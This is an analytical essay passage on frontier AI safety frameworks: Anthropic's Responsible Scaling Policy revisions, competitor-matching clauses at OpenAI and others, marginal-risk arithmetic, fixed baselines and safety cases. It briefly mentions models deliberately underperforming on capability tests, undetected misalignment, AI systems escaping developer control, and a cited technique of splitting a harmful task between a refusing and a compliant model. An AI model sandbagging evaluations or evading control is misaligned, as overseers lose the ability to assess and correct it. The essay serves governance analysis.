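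The clause would have replaced the fixed 2023 baseline with a world that already contained the competitor's model. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional. GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, made the condition about competitors much more prominent. Previously, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if a competitor was careless. It now starts with weaker requirements and adopts stricter ones if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead over them. The safeguards already in place stayed the same, so the change mainly affects future models.

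### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, says that the previous policy aimed at acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The same problem arose earlier when Developer A shut down and its customers moved to C. The policy acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

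The thresholds had also turned out to be vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it had little to show them because it was unsure whether its models had crossed one. The US government had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

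Another reason was that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to provide alone. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which has defined five levels of security for model weights. The fifth is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it will require help from national security agencies.

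This example is weaker than it looks, because the fact that RAND's fifth level is impossible today does not show that the fourth is. At its highest threshold, version 2.2 required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the weights. GovAI equates this with the fourth level, which version 3.0 also moved from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic did warn in version 2.2 that the highest threshold might require more than this minimum, but it also said there, nine months before version 3.0, that it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning.

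Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily. It says it rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

Karnofsky gave another reason, which GovAI summarizes. When crossing a threshold triggers an expensive safeguard or a pause, a company has an incentive not to admit that it has crossed it. Making the consequences less burdensome should therefore make the company more honest about its models, but it also means that the admission leads to less action.

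### The same threshold in two columns

Version 3.4 of the policy lists four thresholds. For each, it sets out what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, and what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do.

Anthropic's own commitments nearly match its recommendations for the industry at the lowest threshold. If a model could help someone with basic training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, and it expects to meet its industry recommendation. The commitments and recommendations differ much more at the threshold for automated research and development (R&D), where AI dramatically accelerates AI progress.

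| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Complete ambitious research projects on security | A strong argument that theft would not make even top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which probably requires RAND's fourth level |
| Misuse by customers | Become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it rewards for reporting them | A strong argument that the product would not make any user, even one backed by such a state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
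| Misuse by insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior | A strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access would get no significant help, with controls that also bind the chief executive |
| Models with dangerous goals | Assess its models' behavior systematically, partly by examining their internal workings | A strong argument that training has not given the models dangerous goals, or that they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

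Anthropic's plans consist mostly of tasks, while its recommendations call for results, so it can complete every task and still run a risk that its recommendations would not allow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6, 2026, the company met its goal for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system and compared the results with those of the outsiders who tested its bioweapon classifiers between April and September. This is useful progress, but finding more jailbreaks than outside testers does not show how many remain.

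The recommendations come closer to an absolute standard, though they don't specify a number either. Whether a developer meets them depends on what counts as a "strong argument" and a "significant" increase, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may judge this very differently. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are good enough.

### Three situations involving competitors

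An appendix to version 3.4 describes when Anthropic will go beyond its own plan. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated R&D threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
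| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

When Anthropic is ahead, it holds itself to something like an absolute standard, which no longer applies if a competitor catches up. When all its competitors are careful, the standard is relative to theirs but still has a minimum, because they too must have contained the risk. The promise to copy competitors' better safeguards is based purely on comparison with them and supports the "race to the top".

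Suppose Developer A from the earlier example adopted this appendix, and all three developers were about to have highly capable models. The first promise would not apply, because A has no lead. The second would not apply either, even if B had become very safe, because C runs a 2% yearly risk and cannot argue that it has contained that risk. One careless competitor is therefore enough to release A from its promise to delay. A would have to copy any affordable safeguard that is better than its own, but it could proceed at ten times the limit. If C left the market and B contained its risk, A would have to match B or wait.

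The evidence required makes a delay even less likely. Companies keep much of their safety work secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When it cannot tell, it promises only to use its best judgment. The policy also says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Admitting to a high risk

Version 3 replaces some of the old commitments with reporting requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also disclose in the report when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. A company that judged itself only against its peers would have no reason to disclose this.

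If Anthropic decides that the industry is imposing a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal contribution to that risk is small, it must explain its decision to the public more fully. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, say how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

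Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

This is stricter than the old footnote, which left the decision to lower safeguards to the company's ordinary process for changing the policy. Under that process, the board had to approve changes but only had to consult the trust. But the extra approval is needed only if Anthropic itself judges that the absolute risk is high and that the marginal argument played a major role. And nobody outside the company's own governance can refuse permission the way Britain's nuclear regulator can.

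### Reaching the research threshold

The automated R&D threshold shows how hard it is to write a capability threshold that people can apply. Version 2.2 estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, from roughly 4.2-fold growth in computing power, 2.8-fold gains from better algorithms and threefold gains from improvements made after the main training. Two years' progress in one year would therefore mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the idea of compressing two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, since doubling productivity may not double the pace of progress.

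In July 2026, version 3.4 added another condition. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year and would now have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, because compute triples twice a year instead of once, but the threshold is not crossed because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace is weak evidence of that. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

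The first test of the new wording produced a close result. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its leading indicators showed acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

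Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's account of that evidence.

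On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner found the statement in an amendment to the company's share prospectus but found no separate announcement. The company based this determination on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document published one day earlier, the company's newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. If Anthropic had waited for measurements, it would have acted after the research that caused the acceleration was done.

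The declaration partly supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Under version 2.2, the equivalent finding would have required security against theft by states and a full argument that Anthropic had reduced the risk from its models' goals to an acceptable level. Under version 3.4, it mainly triggers the company's own plan, much of which was already under way. Anthropic did admit to crossing the threshold when doing so required less of it. But it was also about to sell shares, and companies can be sued for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so the new policy may not be why it made the declaration.

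### Objections to the new version

GovAI's main concern was that, without a commitment to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A pause would also have been a believable sign that the danger was serious, because it would have hurt Anthropic. GovAI doubted that a report in which Anthropic admitted a high risk but justified deployment would have the same effect. It was less worried than others, though, because it had never thought a pause likely, and the footnote already gave Anthropic a way to avoid one. GovAI thought that keeping the promise and then using the footnote might have been worse, because Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

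Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. This shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise, and since version 3.1 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may do so whenever it thinks fit. But a pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training more powerful models or using them internally, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Amodei still regards stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

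GovAI also thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its competitors. For example, it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. GovAI argued that if the real obstacle is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Competition is a hard reason to use for dismissing these suggestions, since board approval is a small burden and lobbying for rules that bind everyone puts no company at a disadvantage. Anthropic partly answered in November, when Amodei proposed legislation in his essay.

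Another weakness is that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. METR's work shows that Anthropic will accept outside scrutiny before it has to, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers. The contractor lapse became public through a Risk Report, which suggests that self-reporting has some value. However, Anthropic took 11 months to correct the problem.

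### Does the policy imply too much confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, make a more fundamental criticism. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they examined five companies' frameworks, including the March 2025 version of Anthropic's, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. They think developers should publish a figure for the total risk, including risks nobody has yet identified, and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits.

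Collman and colleagues compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield. A framework built on thresholds helps the developer avoid the mines it can detect and may encourage it to build better detectors, but it makes little allowance for the mines it can't detect. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test does not prove that the model lacks it, particularly if the model can deliberately underperform. In its policy, Anthropic said that highly persuasive AI might be risky but that it did not yet understand the risk well enough to include it. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is no reason to assume that a risk is small.

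Later events partly support them. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks as a danger to investigate, though not as a formal threshold. GovAI notes that version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic no longer expected such attacks to be catastrophic. The same year, Anthropic's Mythos system found the software vulnerabilities described earlier, yet version 3.4 still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

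The authors also criticized Anthropic for removing version 1.0's promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. In version 2.2, the company still promised procedures and exercises for pausing training, and said it would warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen. But the financial promise was more useful, because exercises would not cover salaries during a long pause.

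One objection to demanding numbers is that any figure for unknown risks would be a guess, and a precise number for AI could give false reassurance. Even the first large study of reactor accidents greatly understated its uncertainty. Collman and colleagues answer that publishing a guess lets other people see and challenge its assumptions, while an unpublished guess still influences decisions. They expect an honest estimate to show that continuing is reckless, but someone who disagrees could still want the estimate.

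Anthropic's newer reports partly address the criticism. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) directly discusses misalignment that the company's tests might have missed, where misalignment means goals or behavior that the developer did not intend. It claims that severe misalignment of this kind, present across a model's behavior, is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

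Those words cover a wide range of risks. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that a model is misaligned and the safeguards fail is 0.4%, leaving aside the report's other claims. That is 40 times the limit in the earlier example of three developers. If "very unlikely" means 0.01%, the chance is 0.004%, which is within the limit.

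## Clauses that let a company match a less careful competitor

Anthropic is one of several companies that have left themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. Williams and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks that 13 developers had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk a model adds beyond that from competitors' models. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI sets the most explicit conditions for doing less.

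### OpenAI's four conditions

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, had no clause letting the company match a less careful competitor. The second version, from April 2025, covers three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

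A short section headed "Marginal risk" makes an exception. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of ability, on four conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
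- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which also applied when a competitor was only about to pass a threshold. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met all four conditions, and it does not define "meaningfully". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it.

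Competitors' models also count in OpenAI's ordinary assessments. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. None of the four conditions applies at this step. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards on a new model because a rival's were weak, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had done so.

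OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when it classed its Astra model as the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has no competitor clause and rules out releasing a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. Because both documents are in force, the competitor clause in the first may give OpenAI less freedom than it seems to, although OpenAI also judges what is acceptable.

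### Provisions at four other companies

The other four companies refer to competitors more briefly. The table shows what their frameworks contained in October 2025. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

| Company | What it compares its model with | What a competitor's model could change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security | How well Google DeepMind protects its model's weights |
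| Meta | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a "critical" risk |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | The level of risk that Microsoft assigns to the model |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks |

OpenAI's clause is an exception for models that have already crossed a threshold. At Meta and Microsoft, and perhaps at Amazon, the comparison helps determine whether a model crosses one. Amazon does not mention competitors' models, but its phrase "existing tools" could include them.

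Meta's test is the most permissive if read literally. A model is a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. An attacker who could not use Meta's model would use the rival's, so the attack does not depend on Meta's model. The same reasoning applies to the rival's model, so neither is critical, though either would be enough for the attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. The classification matters because Meta promises to stop development only if a model is a critical risk that it cannot reduce. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that Meta's lower thresholds depend on how much help a model gives, so a model not classed as critical might still get some safeguards.

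Google DeepMind has narrowed its provision. In February 2025 it said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but kept a provision that it might adjust its security if a model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This is a fairly reasonable use of comparison, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download.

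No company appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards under one of these provisions. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not done so, because it has promised to make such a change public. It is much weaker evidence about the other companies. If Microsoft decided that a model added little to what open-weight models could already do, it would give the model a lower risk rating and have nothing to announce.

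OpenAI's most visible recent changes have been toward more caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer, after a security incident and early signs that Astra might be a Critical model, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and extended its monitoring. No careless rival was involved, so the episode did not test the clause. The clause would be tested if another developer released a model as capable as Astra with no protection.

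### The case for matching a careless rival

Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that can guide a novice through all five laboratory steps in the earlier example. That example assumes, using invented figures, that 100 people a year try to cause an epidemic and that with such a model their combined attempts carry a 1% yearly risk of causing one. If all 100 know about the rival's model and can use it as easily as any other, the risk is 1% whether or not a second company spends money on safeguards for its own equally capable model.

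Safeguards can be a substantial burden. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and evaluation takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Filters against dangerous biology are also likely to block some students and vaccine researchers, who may then switch to the careless rival and help it grow. The engineers who maintain a useless filter could instead be working on a danger that their company can reduce.

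Stating the exception in advance also has some merit, because a company that promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens may break the promise quietly when the pressure becomes too great. Under OpenAI's clause, the company would have to say publicly that a competitor had released something dangerous and that its own safeguards had lost much of their value, and governments might pay attention to that statement.

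Koessler and colleagues support limiting the risk that AI adds rather than the total risk. The clauses also build on this idea, and OpenAI in effect applies it to a danger that a competitor's AI has already worsened.

Companies in older industries are not allowed to lower their safety standards to match a competitor's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its standards because a competitor had killed more people. Airport security is a closer parallel to AI than aircraft design is, because a hijacker turned away at one airport can try another. Governments therefore require screening at every airport. An AI company can't impose safeguards on its rivals, so it has to decide what to do if they refuse to adopt them.

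The argument for matching a competitor is sound if its assumptions hold. Williams and colleagues break the decision into three steps. The company must establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that matching the rival would leave the total risk about the same.

### Judging a rival's model from outside

The first step is difficult because companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic had full access to Claude Opus 4 and still could not determine whether the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold. A competitor would have had to rely on public test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Companies sometimes evaluate one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but a careless developer is probably the least likely to cooperate.

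The second step is no easier, because companies keep some safeguards secret and others do not show in a model's answers. If a tester gets a rival's model to explain a dangerous procedure, the tester will see that the model failed to refuse, but not whether the rival's monitoring later flagged the conversation and closed the account. OpenAI lists monitoring and restricting access to trusted users as alternatives to refusal. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques. According to Williams and colleagues, companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they probably can't measure anyone else's.

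Misjudging a rival does more harm in one direction than the other. If a company underestimates the danger of a rival's model or overestimates the rival's safeguards, it keeps its own protection and little is lost. If it makes the opposite mistake, it removes protection that was doing some good. The chance of making this mistake grows with the number of rivals. With eight competitors and a 5% chance of wrongly judging each one to be dangerous and unprotected, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 34% if the errors are independent. Commercial pressure may push the figure higher, since the mistaken conclusion would let the company spend less on safeguards.

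OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent this. It would work much better if OpenAI said what evidence it would need, or let someone with no stake in the answer review the evidence.

### When attackers can choose between models

The third step depends on the type of harm and on what counts as a meaningful increase. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so the increase should be measured in number of deaths or percentage points, not as a proportion. OpenAI doesn't say which it means.

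Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold for the total risk from deliberate misuse to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level.

Attackers can turn to a rival's model only if they know about it, and they might not, because its dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge. Someone who has heard of only one or two popular chatbots will try those first, and may give up if the chatbots refuse.

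Attackers must also be able to switch models easily. Moving from one website to another takes minutes, but running a large open-weight model may take expensive hardware and some technical skill. The untrained attackers whom companies worry about most will probably find this hardest.

Two unprotected models must also be no more useful together than one. Williams and colleagues consider this the least likely of the three conditions to hold, because models have different strengths. They cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who describe how an attacker can give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that does not.

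The table applies these conditions to the 100 attackers. The company's safeguards, when it keeps them, stop 99% of the risk.

| Situation | Yearly risk if the company keeps its safeguards | Yearly risk if it drops them |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 can easily use the rival's model, and a second model adds nothing | 1% | 1% |
| 40 do not know about the rival's model or cannot run it, and try the company's instead | 0.6% | 1% |
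| All 100 can use both models, which together are half again as effective as one | 1% | 1.5% |

In the second case the safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the 0.01% limit in the earlier example, even though most attackers can get around them. The brief by Williams and colleagues has no data on how attackers choose between models, so nobody can say which row is most accurate. The company's argument would be strongest if the rival's model were famous, free, easy to run and just as capable, and weak if that model were obscure.

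### When each system is a danger by itself

The argument that attackers could simply switch to a competitor's model does not apply to harms that need no attacker. If a chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice or encourages a suicidal user, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company adds to the harm by exposing more users. OpenAI's clause would not apply to these cases, because it covers only the three tracked kinds of ability. However, one of those is AI self-improvement, which could lead to a loss of control without any attacker.

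Suppose the rival's system has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control. If a second company lowers its own safeguards until its system also has a 1% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%.

The total risk has nearly doubled, from the rival's 1% to 1.99%. If the second company had kept safeguards that held its own risk to 0.1%, the total would have been about 1.1%. If a shared flaw could cause both systems to escape, the chance of at least one escape would be lower than 1.99%. But two systems would then be loose at once, and Williams and colleagues warn that they might amplify each other's harmful behavior or exchange code and strategies.

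More generally, for independent risks of this kind,

added risk = the company's own risk × the chance that no other system causes the catastrophe.

A company whose systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe can claim to add only 0.01 percentage points of risk if everyone else's systems already have a 99% chance of causing it. If the risk from others is much lower, the company's added risk is close to its own absolute risk, and its competitor's behavior barely affects the result.

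*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint using a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Poor security at other laboratories would not reduce that 1%. The post also suggests that, with three to ten leading AI developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of three developers who are each 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The commenter's arithmetic is right, since the total risk is 99.2% and would be 96% without any one of the developers, so each adds only 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total. But the example does little to defend the clauses, because each developer's share looks small only because the other two are so dangerous.

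Another commenter objected that people build advanced AI because they expect to improve the odds of a good future, never on the grounds that they add little risk. That may fairly describe Amodei's position, but OpenAI's clause only requires the company to judge that its change would not make things meaningfully worse.

### A sudden fall and a slow one

Williams and colleagues say that even companies that made all these judgments correctly could end up with lower standards, either quickly or slowly.

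In the quick version of a race to the bottom, one developer abandons its safeguards and the others follow to avoid a disadvantage. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C had yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. If A and B both relaxed to 1.9%, they would still be more protective than C, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would rise from about 2.6% to 5.7%. OpenAI's fourth condition would therefore allow a very large fall in standards. Its second condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, ought to prevent this, but that safeguard depends almost entirely on how honestly and accurately a company judges overall risk.

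If A and B both followed the fourth condition, they could not keep undercutting each other, because A could fall only to just above B's level and B could not then drop below A. But a developer like C that follows no such rule could still set the minimum for everyone else.

Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take account of the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will. Standards can then start to fall before any company has done anything careless. OpenAI's clause avoids this by requiring confirmation that the rival has acted.

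The slow version is harder to notice. Suppose companies regard any increase in risk below 15% as too small to matter, and compare each change with the most dangerous models already available. One company loosens its safeguards and raises the risk by 10%. The next company starts from the new level and does the same. After ten such steps the risk is

1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 (ten times) ≈ 2.6

times what it was, and every step passed the test. This is the same arithmetic as predicate creep in medical devices, but AI companies can get through the steps much faster. Three developers that each released four models a year would need only ten months. If they had measured every change from the original level, the second step would have failed, because two increases of 10% make 21%.

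Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice its water heating up. They add that the Frontier Model Forum, which includes several of these companies, has itself warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparison with existing models could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects especially to companies justifying each open-weight release by comparison with the last one. This objection is strong because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

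### Would a fixed baseline solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to keep measuring risk against a fixed baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe by itself while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

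Suppose each year's best models add 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic, and companies have agreed that AI may add at most 0.05. If they measure the increase from the previous year's models, it is always 0.02 and they never reach the limit. Measured from 2023, the increase is 0.02 in the first year, 0.04 in the second and 0.06 in the third, when the companies have to act. A fixed baseline therefore accounts for risk that builds up gradually, and a competitor's release cannot change it.

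Some companies already use a baseline that does not depend on competitors' models for part of their assessment. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningfully more help with a biological or chemical weapon than the tools of 2021 did. Google DeepMind compares the harm a model could cause with what would happen without generative AI. But the companies use these baselines to judge whether a model is dangerous, not to decide how much protection it needs. OpenAI could find that a model was far above the 2021 baseline and still lower the model's safeguards because a rival had none. To prevent that, the company would also have to use the 2021 baseline to measure the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

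The baseline must also stay fixed. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a comparison with internet search in 2026 is partly a comparison with other AI models.

The old baseline also becomes harder to test against over time. To measure how much a model helps, researchers can give it to one group of volunteers and restrict another to the tools of 2023, but they cannot make the second group forget what they have since learned from AI. Other things will have changed too, such as the price of laboratory equipment and the quality of defenses against disease. Someone has to decide whether to count those changes, and a company could choose whichever answer made its model look safer.

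The choice is easier for loss of control. Koessler and colleagues distinguish dangers that AI makes worse from dangers that it creates, such as a rogue AI system. Before advanced AI systems existed, the chance that one would escape its developer's control was roughly zero, so the increase over a pre-AI baseline is effectively the absolute risk.

Measuring risk against a fixed baseline does not refute a company's claim that its restraint achieves nothing. If a rival has released an unprotected model and every attacker has switched to it, the risk is much higher than it was in 2023, but the careful company's safeguards prevent none of it. A fixed baseline also does not show who is responsible for reducing the risk. If six companies have each released a model that could help the same attacker, each can truthfully say that the risk would be almost as high without its model.

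A company could reasonably publish both measurements. The increase in risk since 2023 would show how dangerous the situation had become, and the comparison with competitors would show how much the company's own safeguards still helped. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using and be more open about what drives the risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which no company can do alone if most of the risk comes from its competitors.

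## Safety cases: arguing that a particular system is safe enough

A developer that has settled on a limit and a baseline still has to show that a particular system meets them. In several hazardous industries, operators do this by writing a structured argument called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The Ministry of Defence also came to require them for military equipment.

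The operator has to show that a plant is safe, so a regulator can refuse permission to run it without showing that it is dangerous. The operator must also keep the safety case up to date from the start of design until it takes the plant out of service.

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this reactor is acceptably safe to run at this site". That claim is too broad to test directly, so the operator divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again until each is narrow enough for a test result, a calculation or an inspection record to support it. The arguments explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together support the claim above. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, and someone who doubts the top claim can follow the branches down to the weak point.

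An operator can write a safety case for an absolute claim, such as a yearly risk of death below 1 in 10,000, or for the claim that its product is no more dangerous than a rival's, so someone still has to decide which standard to apply.

### An argument that the model cannot do it

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an "inability argument", which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a claim that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans and colleagues (2024) develop a template for cyberattacks. They start with risk models, which describe how an attack might happen. From these they derive proxy tasks that stand in for the attack, define the settings in which evaluators run the tasks, and connect the results to the safety case's main claim.

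The table fills in the template for an invented model that a company wants to offer on a public website.

| Part of the case | Content | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Offering the model to the public does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattack | The company may not have defined "unacceptable" |
| Risk model | A criminal gang with modest skills uses the model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records | The worst attack may come from skilled hackers whom the model makes faster |
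| Proxy tasks | Find a flaw in unfamiliar software, write a program that exploits it, and spread through a practice network | A real gang may be able to buy the exploit and skip two of the tasks |
| Evaluation setting | The model tries each task 50 times, with the tools an attacker would have | Attackers may find better tools after the release |
| Result | The model never writes a working exploit or spreads through the network | The model may succeed on the 51st attempt, or may have failed on purpose |

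The company reasons that a model able to help the gang would have completed the tasks, and this one did not. That reasoning is valid only if the tasks are no harder than the attack and the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. The number of attempts also matters, because after 50 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. An attacker with that success rate and 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

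Goemans and colleagues point out that developers were already running tests of this kind but did not spell out why the results would mean the whole system was safe. Writing the argument down lets critics object to a particular row of the table instead of the company's general attitude. Goemans and colleagues offer their template as a proof of concept, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* does not claim that the inability argument it sketches would be sound, even for the next few models.

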